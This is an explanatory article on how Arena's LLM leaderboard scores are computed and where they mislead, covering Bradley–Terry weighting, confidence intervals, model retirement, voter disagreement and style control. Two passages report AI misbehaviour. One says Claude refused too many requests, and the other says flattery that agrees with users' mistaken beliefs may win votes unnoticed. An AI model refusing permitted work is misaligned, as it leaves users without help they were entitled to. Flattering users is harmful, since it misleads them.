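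Arena corrects for this by weighting each battle by the inverse of how often its pair meets. Each of the 1,000 votes between A and C would count a tenth as much as a vote between A and B, and the leads would return to 35 and 70 points. This is meant to recover the scores Arena would get if every pair met equally often.

According to the policy, the scores therefore remain unbiased however Arena sets the sampling probabilities. The weights do correct for some pairs meeting more often than others, but they can't correct for pairs that never meet. The scores also depend on which models are on the list. If one company adds five similar models, a rival that does unusually well against them will score higher, because each of the five pairs counts in full.

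Weighting also makes the scores noisier, because a few votes on a rare pair can count heavily. When Arena introduced its current scheme in July 2025, it reported wider confidence intervals and expected more ties in the ranking, especially for models with few votes.

### Links between the models

If two groups of models were never compared with each other, votes could rank the models within each group but couldn't show which group was better. The comparisons must therefore connect all the models in one network. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that even a connected network doesn't guarantee that ratings can be fitted.

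Suppose a new model wins its first 20 battles, all against opponents that score 1000. The chance of that record is 15% if the model's score is 1400, 82% if it is 1800, and 98% if it is 2200. A higher score always makes the record more likely, so no score fits best. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the same problem in terms of win probabilities, which the fit pushes to 0 or 1.

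Lester Ford gave the exact condition in 1957. For every way of splitting the models into two groups, each group must contain a model that has beaten a model in the other. A chain of wins then leads from any model to any other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains that, once the anchor is fixed, the fit has exactly one solution if and only if this condition holds.

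Arena rarely has to rate a model with no losses, because it waits for at least 1,000 votes before listing a model. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe penalizing very large scores in the calculation. This guarantees a finite score, but for a model with no losses, the size of the penalty would largely determine that score.

Weak links can be a problem even when the condition holds. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 left the site that June, so it had no battles against models that arrived after July. Its 49-point lead over its successor might have reflected the change of opponents or voters. Arena's builders brought it back to check, and after about 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. Battles against retired models also help connect the network, since two current models that have both played the same retired one can be compared indirectly through it. Arena continues to use those votes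 after the retired model leaves the leaderboard.

### Confidence intervals

A score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and Arena has used two methods to show how uncertain it is. The first was the bootstrap, which draws battles at random from the voting record, with replacement, to build a new set of the same size. Some battles appear several times and others not at all. The method then fits the scores to this set and repeats the process 100 times or more. The middle 95% of a model's scores form its confidence interval.

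This was slow with 1.7 million battles. Clayton cut the time for 100 rounds from over 19 minutes to 8 seconds, partly by noticing that the record contained only about 22,000 different combinations of two models and a result. The faster program draws the number of times each combination occurs instead of drawing battles one at a time.

The second method calculates the interval from a formula. With enough votes, the errors in the scores follow a normal distribution. Its spread depends on how sharply the likelihood falls as the scores move away from the best fit, and on how much the individual votes vary. The result is called a sandwich estimate because the formula places the second quantity between two copies of the inverse of the first. The estimate stays valid when the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately right, though the interval is then for the best-fitting score and not for any deeper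 measure of strength. The builders recommended this method in their 2024 paper, but according to Arena's changelog, the site used the bootstrap until July 2025. The two methods gave nearly identical intervals.

*Arena-Rank*'s sample calculation gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 1124.07 with a variance of 10.85. The standard error is the square root of the variance, 3.29, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of ±6.46 points.

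For a model that wins about half its battles, the margin on its score is roughly 680 / √n points after n decisive votes. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,255 votes in late November 2026, which gives a margin of 10 points, the same as Arena's published margin. Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,109 votes, which gives 2.3 points, against a published 3. Published margins can be wider because of the weighting and because the opponents' scores are also uncertain. A model with the minimum 1,000 votes would have a margin of about 22 points, so its interval could easily cover that week's entire top ten.

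In the worked example, each pair had only 100 votes. A's 35-point lead over B has a margin of error of about 56 points, so B could well be the better model.

### Rank spread

Since November 2025, Arena has given each model two kinds of rank. The raw rank is the model's place in the list of scores, with no ties. The rank spread is the range from the best to the worst rank that the model could hold, given the confidence intervals:

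best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

In the late-November ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon's interval ran from 1517 to 1537. No model's lower limit was above 1537, so Gemini 4 Carbon's best rank was 1. Three other models in the top ten had upper limits above 1517, so its worst rank was 4, assuming no model further down had an interval wide enough to reach above 1517. Claude Opus 4.7, in tenth place, had an interval from 1497 to 1505. Three models had intervals entirely above that range, so its best rank was 4.

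Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that definition, the models in first and tenth place were tied because both could be fourth, even though their intervals were 12 points apart. Rounding in the published figures could change this case, but the definition is clearly loose. Scores are a better way to compare two particular models.

Two models may be distinguishable even if their intervals overlap. Gemini 4 Argon had a rating of 1520 ±5 and Muse Wonder 1512 ±6, so their intervals overlapped by three points. If the errors were independent, the margin on the difference would be √(5² + 6²), or 7.8 points, and the 8-point difference would just exceed it.

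In another respect, the rank spread isn't cautious enough. The sample calculation sets each model's margin separately, and about one in 20 such intervals will miss the true value, which would be about 21 of the 427 models in the text ranking. The 2024 paper used wider intervals, designed so that all of them would be right at once with high probability.

### Arena-Rank

The code behind the first leaderboards was part of FastChat, an open project that nobody maintained after Arena became a company. In late 2025 LMArena replaced that code with Arena-Rank, a free Python package. LMArena says the package produces all its current leaderboards. Arena-Rank includes the weighting and the formula for confidence intervals, and it runs more than 30 times as fast as the old code. A user can load a public set of Arena votes and print a ranking in about a dozen lines of code.

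This makes the calculation easy to check. Someone who doubts that ties should count as half a win can leave them out and refit the scores. But the package starts from a finished table of battles, so running it doesn't test the earlier steps that remove repeated prompts or suspicious voters. Arena also releases only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can't recompute the current scores.

### What a gap means

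For each rating lead, the table gives the expected win rate, ignoring ties, and the number of decisive votes between the two models needed to shrink the 95% margin of error to the size of the lead.

| Lead | Expected win rate | Head-to-head votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | 18,500 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 15 points | 52.2% | 2,100 |
| 26 points | 53.7% | 690 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 50 |

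A model with a 10-point lead has an expected win rate 1.44 percentage points above half. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), which falls to 1.44 percentage points when n, the number of votes, is about 4,600. Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed. These figures are minimums, because a model with a true lead of 10 points will show a smaller lead in about half of all samples. Arena would need roughly twice as many votes to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

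Few pairs of models are matched that often. Detecting the seven-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon would take about 9,500 decisive votes between the two, and Carbon had fewer than half that many against all its opponents combined. Arena mostly relies on indirect comparisons, which are less efficient. Distinguishing two models 10 points apart using only their battles with other models would take about 9,300 decisive votes for each, even if the opponents' scores were known exactly.

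## Testing whether one score per model fits the votes

A Bradley–Terry fit produces a score for every model even when no set of scores matches the votes well. In the worked example, all three fitted win rates were off by five percentage points, which a reader could not tell from the scores alone.

Giving each model one score implies that odds multiply along any chain of models. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly. It also implies that the odds stay the same regardless of the prompt, the voter or the date. Researchers have tested these assumptions on Arena's public data, and each one fails to some degree. Most of the failures are too small to reorder the leaderboard much, but some matter for particular comparisons.

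### Chains and cycles

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) measures how far the chain rule fails overall, using 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. The best single-score fit loses 0.0034 bits per vote compared with knowing each pair's own win rate. For a close pair, that is equivalent to an error of just over three percentage points in the win rate. Some of this loss is due to chance, since by a rough calculation a sample of this size would show a loss of about 0.002 bits per vote even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right.

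A cycle is a more visible failure. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) found one in Arena's votes on tasks involving images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash, and no three scores can reproduce all of these results. The cycle did not affect first place, because an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every other model in the same data.

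A cycle can arise even when every voter is consistent. Suppose one voter prefers model A to B and B to C, another prefers B to C and C to A, and a third prefers C to A and A to B. Each model then beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. Arena pools votes from many people on many kinds of prompt, so its data are likely to contain some cycles.

### Related models

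The chain rule fails more predictably for models from the same family. Two versions of one model might write nearly the same letter about a broken boiler, so the vote depends on the few details that differ. If the newer version usually gets those details right, it will usually win. When it faces an unrelated model, the letters also differ in tone, length and layout, and voters' varied tastes bring the result closer to even. The economist Gérard Debreu made a similar point in 1960 about choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music.

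Bakshi and colleagues tested this on their 1.8 million votes. They labelled each pair of models by family relationship before looking at the results, then added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × (θ_i − θ_j)

Unrelated pairs have a k of 1. A higher k means the votes are more lopsided than the gap in scores implies. With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

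| Relationship | k, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | k with ties as half wins | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one laboratory | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Meta's Llama 3 came in versions with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Based on their results against the same other models, the larger version should win 60.3% of their battles, a lead of 73 points on Arena's scale. It won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, a lead of 105 points, and with so many votes chance can't explain the difference. In a smaller sample of 229 decisive votes, a preview version of Yi-Large beat the standard version 65% of the time, against a predicted 55%.

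One way to explain the pattern is to treat each answer's appeal as the model's score plus random noise with variance σ². If the noise in the two answers has correlation ρ, the difference in appeal has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). Similar answers share much of their noise, which cancels out and leaves the gap in scores easier to see. Compared with an unrelated pair whose correlation is ρ₀, the multiplier is approximately

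k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ))

If unrelated models share no noise, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between versions of the same model.

The effect remained when Bakshi and colleagues removed repeated prompts, kept only English prompts, separated code from other topics, and dropped each model's first four weeks. However, the main estimates leave out ties, and counting the many ties between related models as half wins, as Arena does, removes about half of the excess. In the 2025 data, all three multipliers are above 1 and together are unlikely to be due to chance, but there were too few votes to establish each one separately.

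The correction makes little difference to the leaderboard as a whole. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, so related pairs had little influence on the scores. Adding the multipliers changed scores by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most. No model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. Even a k of 1.37 would only widen Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Gemini 4 Argon from seven points to about ten.

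The failure matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. The scores put the log-odds of a win about 9% too close to zero, which represents even odds. In simulations, the estimated win rate stayed about 2.5 percentage points off no matter how many votes against other opponents the researchers added. About 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within three points, and more direct votes would improve the estimate further.

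### Changing prompts and retired models

A model's score combines votes from its whole time on the site. What people ask changes over time, but many models leave, so scores don't all reflect the same changes. For example, if a model was good at languages other than English but left before prompts in those languages became more common, fewer of its votes would come from prompts that tested that strength.

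The Cohere-led team that counted repeated prompts also simulated this problem. It invented four models, A to D, and two kinds of task, and gave each pair of models a different win rate on each task. B, for instance, beat D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. The simulation then ran in two phases:

1. In the first phase, 1,000 battles came mostly from the first task.
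2. In the second phase, the mix shifted towards the second task for another 1,000 battles.
3. In one version all four models took part throughout. In the other, D retired after the first phase.
4. The team computed Bradley–Terry scores from all the battles in each version, using Arena's own code.

The two versions produced completely different rankings. When D retired, A and D ranked lower than in the full contest, and B and C ranked higher.

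As a simplified example, suppose that the first phase contained only the first task, the second phase contained only the second, and B and D met equally often in each. B would win 55% of their battles, a lead of about 35 points. If D retired after the first phase, B's record against it would stay at 90%, a lead of about 382 points, because B would never play the second-phase battles, most of which it would have lost. Arena's weighting doesn't correct this, because it adjusts for how many votes a pair has but not for which prompts produced them.

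The team also simulated seven models with known ratings. A ranking from 2,000 battles was correct when every pair of models could be matched, but the lower four models came out in the wrong order when missing pairings left few links between models. Retiring models from a real leaderboard can create such gaps if the remaining models have few opponents in common.

Both simulations show that retiring models can distort a ranking, but not how much it has distorted Arena's. A fall from 90% to 20% is probably much larger than most real differences between tasks. The nearest real test is the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which kept its lead when Arena brought it back. GPT-3.5 changed versions in much the same way, and in the December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update its older version scored 1106 against 1112 for the newer one. If a change in prompts or voters had generally inflated retired models' scores,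 the older GPT-3.5 should have benefited too.

Retirement was more common than Arena's public records showed. In spring 2025, the Cohere-led team found 47 models listed as retired in Arena's code and another 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles without any announcement. Among models whose weights anyone could download, 87.8% were retired or inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary models. The team also said the retirement rules were too vague to check. It proposed retiring the bottom 30% within each of three groups (proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source) so that no group lost most of its links to the rest.

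LMArena promised in reply to explain retirements more clearly and to mark which models had retired. According to Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a public list now records every model that has left battle mode. Arena may retire a model because it is no longer available, because its maker has released a newer one in the same series, or because several companies offer cheaper and better models. The list lets outsiders identify scores based on old votes, but Arena still fits those votes together with new ones.

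### Votes on follow-up questions

In May 2025 Arena launched an interface that let people continue a conversation after voting. If the voter prefers one answer, both models in the next battle receive that answer as part of the conversation. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen.

LMArena's July 2025 analysis compared scores from the first vote in each conversation with scores from all votes. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, and raised the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

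Part of the reason seems to be that models have to continue conversations that other models started. When the preceding answer came from another Gemini model, Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline from the first vote to the second was much smaller, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was smaller still. OpenAI's models showed no such consistent pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been better at long conversations, which would be a real strength that first votes don't measure.

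Because all these votes count, each score combines skill at answering an opening question with skill at taking over someone else's conversation. Both are reasonable to measure, but if the proportion of follow-up votes changes, the scores can change even though the models haven't. The scores can also change with the proportion of battles converted from ordinary chats, which Arena has included since 2026, although Arena's correction for models from the same company should remove some of this effect.

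### Voters who disagree

A single score also averages over people who want different things. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f, in which the average hides a large minority. In one population, 60% of users rank the models from a down to f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In another, users are split into ten equal groups with different opinions, but every group ranks f fourth.

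Both populations produce the same votes. In every pairing, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the time, so Bradley–Terry ranks model a first and model f last in both cases. In the scattered population, everyone's favourite is among the top three. In the divided one, 40% of people like those three least. No method that uses only the total votes for each pair could distinguish the two populations.

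Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule called local stability to protect such minorities. A list of the top k models breaks the rule if more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the divided population, the top three break it because 40% of users prefer f to all of them, and the limit for a list of three is 33%. The ordinary ranking could also break the rule in tests built from Arena data. Their alternative ranking comes close to satisfying it, but requires each user to make several comparisons selected by the method. That would be difficult on a site where many people vote once and leave.

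Another proposal replaces the ranking with a maximal lottery, which assigns each model a probability so that a model drawn with these probabilities wins at least half its battles on average against any opponent. If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of 100%. If three models form a symmetrical cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, each gets a third. Releasing an exact copy of a model doesn't change the other models' probabilities, but it can change their Bradley–Terry scores.

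Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, point out that this method can be very sensitive to who votes. In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree on the first two comparisons but prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin. If 51% of voters are English speakers, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 overall and gets all of the lottery's probability. If 49% are, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, which creates a cycle, and the lottery gives models 1 and 3 a probability of about 49.5% each.

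Their alternative, a robust lottery, chooses the probabilities that give the best result for the worst-served group. They tried both methods on Arena votes, grouped by prompt language. The ordinary lottery selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, the robust method improved results for the worst-served language and made them slightly worse for the best-served ones.

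For the five pairs of models that language groups disagreed about most, two voters from different groups had a 42% to 47% chance of coming from groups whose majorities preferred opposite models. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better against Claude Opus 4 Thinking in several other languages than in English, although Claude was the stronger model overall. These pairs are the most extreme in the data, so they are little evidence of how much groups typically disagree, and language is only a rough guide to what someone wants. Still, they suggest that Polish or Chinese speakers should check a ranking for their language before relying on the combined one.

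A robust lottery is more useful for choosing a small set of complementary models than for deciding which is best. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) takes a simpler approach to the same problem. It finds that Arena's rankings vary between kinds of prompt, and presents an interface that lets readers decide how much each kind should count instead of accepting the mix that Arena happened to receive. Readers still have to know what they will use the model for.

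### What personal rankings would gain

The most extreme response to disagreement among voters is to rank the models separately for each person. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) did this in *Personalized Benchmarking* for 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times in an early Arena dataset. The average correlation between the personal rankings and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo ratings and only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. They conclude that the overall ranking gives most people almost no information about their own preferences.

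The votes are too few to support such a strong conclusion. The average person in the study submitted 59 different prompts, and there were 20 models, so each model appeared in about six of that person's battles. Even if all six produced a decisive vote, the margin of error on a model's personal score would be nearly 300 points. Some models probably won or lost all of a person's battles, and no finite Bradley–Terry score fits such a record. People with identical tastes would also have produced quite different rankings from so few votes. The Elo and Bradley–Terry results differ widely even though they come from the same votes, which also suggests that the method of calculation matters a great deal here.

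In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted one statistical model to about 115,000 English-language battles, rather than computing separate rankings from a few votes each. They used the model to estimate how much users' tastes in accuracy, length, formatting and tone vary. They then simulated ways of choosing among ten language models for each user, and compared the results with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that was best on average.

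| What guides the choice | When it happens | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | After all ten models have answered | 54% |
| The user's tastes | Before any model answers | 55% |
| The user's tastes and the prompt | After all ten models have answered | 65% |
| Tastes learned from 40 past votes | Before any model answers | 53% |
| Tastes learned from 40 past votes, and the prompt | Before any model answers | 54% |

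The 65% figure requires ten answers to every question and exact knowledge of the user's tastes. A personal leaderboard would be more like choosing one model in advance, which gives 55% if the tastes are known exactly and 53% if the system has to learn them from 40 votes. These rates correspond to gains of about 35 and 21 points on Arena's scale.

That is still a substantial gain, comparable to the gap between first and tenth place in the late-November ranking, so personal taste may matter about as much as the ranking to someone choosing among the leading models. In the simulation, 53% of users had a best model other than the overall winner. But all these win rates are predictions from the fitted model, and no real users voted on the personalised choices. The language models were also mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the differences in style among newer ones may be smaller or larger.

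Users may not need to switch models to get answers they prefer. Fradkin and colleagues also told Gemini 2.5 Pro what each simulated user liked and had it answer 100 prompts again. The new answers had a predicted win rate of 68% against the originals, slightly higher than the rate from picking the best of ten models' ordinary answers. Much of the disagreement between voters may therefore concern features that a model can change on request.

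### Standards that rise over time

People may also change how they judge the same answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this in 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only pairs of models that had stayed the same, because each model was a fixed, dated version or had public weights. Any change in the votes on a pair therefore had to come from the voters, the prompts or the website.

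For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across all votes in the period, the share averaged 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024. The share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

When Chen and colleagues allowed for language, subject, difficulty and length, the share still rose by 1.57 points a month. It also rose among easy English prompts, so harder prompts didn't explain the rise. Changes to the website didn't explain it either, since the share rose between changes.

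Voters seem to have become harder to please. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers, which are based on network addresses, for at least a month each. The share of "both are bad" votes from the same identifier rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Newcomers' first recorded votes were also 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later they arrived, presumably because they had used better models elsewhere before coming to Arena.

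The models on the site improved a great deal between May 2023 and August 2024. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, counting ties as half wins. Yet visitors rejected both answers about as often, in 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, because their standards had risen too.

The comparisons between models were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model in each pair won about 66.5% of decisive votes, and that share changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. A stricter voter holds both answers to the same higher standard, so the better answer usually stays ahead.

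Chen and colleagues checked 18 unchanged models with plenty of votes and found a significant rise in "both are bad" votes for 17 of them. Anyone tracking only those votes would have concluded that nearly all the models had deteriorated. This is a strong argument for asking people to compare answers instead of rating each one. If Arena had asked visitors whether each answer was acceptable, a model tested in August could have looked worse than one tested in January only because voters had become stricter.

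The zero is weaker evidence of stable comparisons than it appears. Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the data, the stronger model's share could have moved by as much as 1.9 percentage points in either direction, or about 15 points on Arena's scale. Opposite changes in individual pairs can also cancel out in the average. In 2023 the share did fall. At one point it was 9.4 percentage points below its May level, and it later settled between four and six points below that level. The votes from those early months were few and covered a small set of models, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the drop.

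Rising standards can also affect the scores because of how "both are bad" votes are counted. Chen and colleagues counted each one as half a win for both models when they computed their own ratings. Suppose the stronger model always wins 66.5% of decisive votes, but the decisive share of all votes falls from 71% to 56%, roughly in line with the trend in 2024. Under that rule, the gap between the two models would shrink from 83 points to 65, although voters' preferences between them had not changed. The order would stay the same, but a given score gap would mean something different at the end of the year than at the start.

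Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in battles as a fixed reference. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in strictness from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that change from the model's results. This reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19. Older models that Arena would otherwise retire could be the reference, and new votes on them would also show whether their scores still hold for current prompts. However, some visitors would get answers from outdated models.

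## Adjusting for length, formatting and tone

Voters can agree and still pick the worse answer. Someone who asks about tenants' rights may not know the law, but can easily see that one reply is longer, has headings and bullet points, and sounds friendly. If those features win votes regardless of content, a developer can raise a model's score by changing the style of its answers without making them more accurate.

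New prompts don't remove the advantage a model gets from length, formatting and tone, because it can answer a question it has never seen in long, cheerful bullet points. More votes don't remove it either, because they only measure the voters' taste more precisely.

The worry became prominent in the summer of 2024, when GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* argues that people would not have expected this from a ranking of peak ability. Its author read the model's battles, particularly those with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and noticed that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks. But Claude also refused too many requests, which voters could reasonably punish.

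### How style control works

Arena's builders responded in August 2024 with style control, which they describe in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model, for length, lists, headings and bold text:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here p is the probability that A's answer wins. Each z measures how far A's answer exceeds B's on one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that excess affects the vote. The fit estimates these coefficients together with the models' scores. Arena's 2026 corrections for votes from converted chats use the same technique.

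Each z begins as a relative difference:

(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

A 20-token gap equals 0.02 on this measure when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. The calculation then expresses the result in standard deviations so that coefficients for different features are comparable.

The fit can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because the length of its answers varies. Suppose A usually writes more than B, but the gap differs from battle to battle. If A wins more often when the gap is larger, the fit attributes part of A's record to length. If A's win rate doesn't change with the gap, these battles are no reason to lower A's rating for verbosity.

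The table gives the published coefficients, and what one standard deviation more of each feature is worth to a model facing an equal opponent.

| Feature | Coefficient | Win rate | Arena points | Coefficient without length in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 50.6% | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% | 3 | 0.056 |

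Length matters far more than the other three features combined. Long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text, so when the builders left length out, the formatting terms absorbed some of its effect, and the coefficient for lists more than tripled. The coefficient for any one feature is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a developer changed that feature alone.

### A worked adjustment

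Suppose model A wins 57% of its decisive votes against model B, a lead of 49 rating points. A's answers are 450 tokens long and B's are 300, with similar formatting.

1. The relative difference in length is (450 − 300) / (450 + 300), or 0.2.
2. If the standard deviation of this measure across all battles is 0.3 (an assumed figure), A's answers are 0.67 standard deviations longer.
3. Multiplying by the coefficient of 0.249 gives 0.166 units of log-odds.
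4. Multiplying by 174 converts this to 29 Arena points.
5. Removing those from A's lead leaves 20 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

With a standard deviation of 0.4, the extra length would account for 22 points of A's lead, leaving 27. The real calculation fits every model at once instead of subtracting points afterwards, but the effect on a single pair is much the same. In an unadjusted ranking, a model whose answers are 50% longer than its rivals' could therefore gain about as many points as separated first and tenth place in late November 2026.

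### What moved in the ranking

The adjustment had little effect at the very top of the ranking but moved several well-known models a long way. The right-hand column covers harder prompts, for which Arena has a separate ranking.

| Model | All prompts, before and after | Hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
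| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS also says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in its own table the model stays sixth overall and gains only one place on hard prompts.

Length has the largest coefficient, but adjusting for formatting moved some models further in the rankings. GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to eighth when adjusted for length alone and to eleventh when adjusted for formatting alone, as one might expect of a model known for its lists. Claude 3 Opus rose only to 14th with the length adjustment but to eighth with the formatting adjustment. The size of a model's correction depends on how unusual its style is as well as on the coefficients.

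Style control had evidently become the default for ordinary chat by August 2025. On August 26, Arena announced that its search ranking would instead default to plain Bradley–Terry scores, because style affected votes differently in search. *Chatbot Arena*, a page on the tracking site LLM Reference, still labels style control as the default view of the text ranking for late October 2026, so the late-November scores probably already include the adjustment.

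### Tone and emojis

In April 2025 the builders extended the method to tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the chatbot's tone in each conversation as one of five categories, from very negative to very positive, then added terms for these categories and for the number of emojis.

| Feature | Coefficient | Coefficient without length and formatting in the fit |
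|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Voters preferred warmth, but its effect was small compared with that of length, which had a coefficient of 0.238 in the same fit. Emojis had almost no effect on average. Adding the extra terms lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7.

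The gaps in win rate look larger for tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these figures don't account for which model wrote each answer. The builders had noticed that newer models sounded more expressive, and newer models are usually better too, so some of those wins probably had little to do with tone. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, perhaps because some people ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy the insults.

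Tone is hard to separate from correctness. LMArena's example of a "negative" answer scolds the user for including an unnecessary detail in a riddle, then gets the riddle wrong. In its "very negative" example, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model correctly replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. A term for tone may therefore capture some of the effect of correctness on votes.

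In July 2025, LMArena reported that the style coefficients had been fairly stable over time. The published length coefficients are consistent with this, as the April 2025 figure was only 0.011 lower than the August 2024 one. Stability matters because Arena fits a single length coefficient to old and new votes together. If voters had grown tired of long answers, that coefficient would have corrected too little for the older votes and too much for the newer ones.

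### Traits that the formula leaves out

Style control removes only the effects of features that someone has thought to measure. The clearest evidence comes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations there. (Zilinskas works for the site.) They added readability, sentence length and vocabulary variety to the usual style controls. They measured variety as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, which makes it nearly independent of an answer's length.

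Varied vocabulary had one of the strongest and steadiest associations with winning. An answer with vocabulary one standard deviation more varied had 16.8% better odds of winning, corresponding to about 27 points on Arena's scale. An increase of one standard deviation corresponded to about 18 points for bold text and about 14 for length. Arena's formula has no term for vocabulary, so any similar advantage on its site would remain in the adjusted scores. That advantage might not be purely stylistic, though, because precise technical terms also make vocabulary more varied.

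Flattery is a more troubling gap in these controls. If a model tells users their plans are excellent, its answer might be labeled positive in tone, and sentiment control would then remove some of the benefit. But if it calmly agrees with a user's mistaken belief, the label could well be neutral. Controls for length and formatting may miss both answers, since neither has to be long or contain bold text. Training a model on votes will reinforce any trait that wins them, even if the developer hasn't identified it.

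Votes can also depend on things that aren't in the text. The rival ranking described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) found that models that reason before answering were less popular with Arena's voters than benchmark scores would predict, and attributed this to the wait.

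### When length and formatting are merits

The adjustment can also remove real differences in quality. A longer answer may be better because it covers an exception that the shorter one missed, and headings may make it easier to use. LMSYS acknowledges this, noting that working through the steps of a reasoning problem makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. It said it hoped to run randomised trials on length and formatting. A trial that changed the presentation and kept the content fixed could separate the effect of presentation from that of content, which isn't possible with votes on ordinary answers.

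The French votes suggest that voters reward longer answers partly for their content. One standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% better odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones. This drop is easier to explain if short answers often leave out something useful and long ones seldom do than if voters simply like the look of a long reply.

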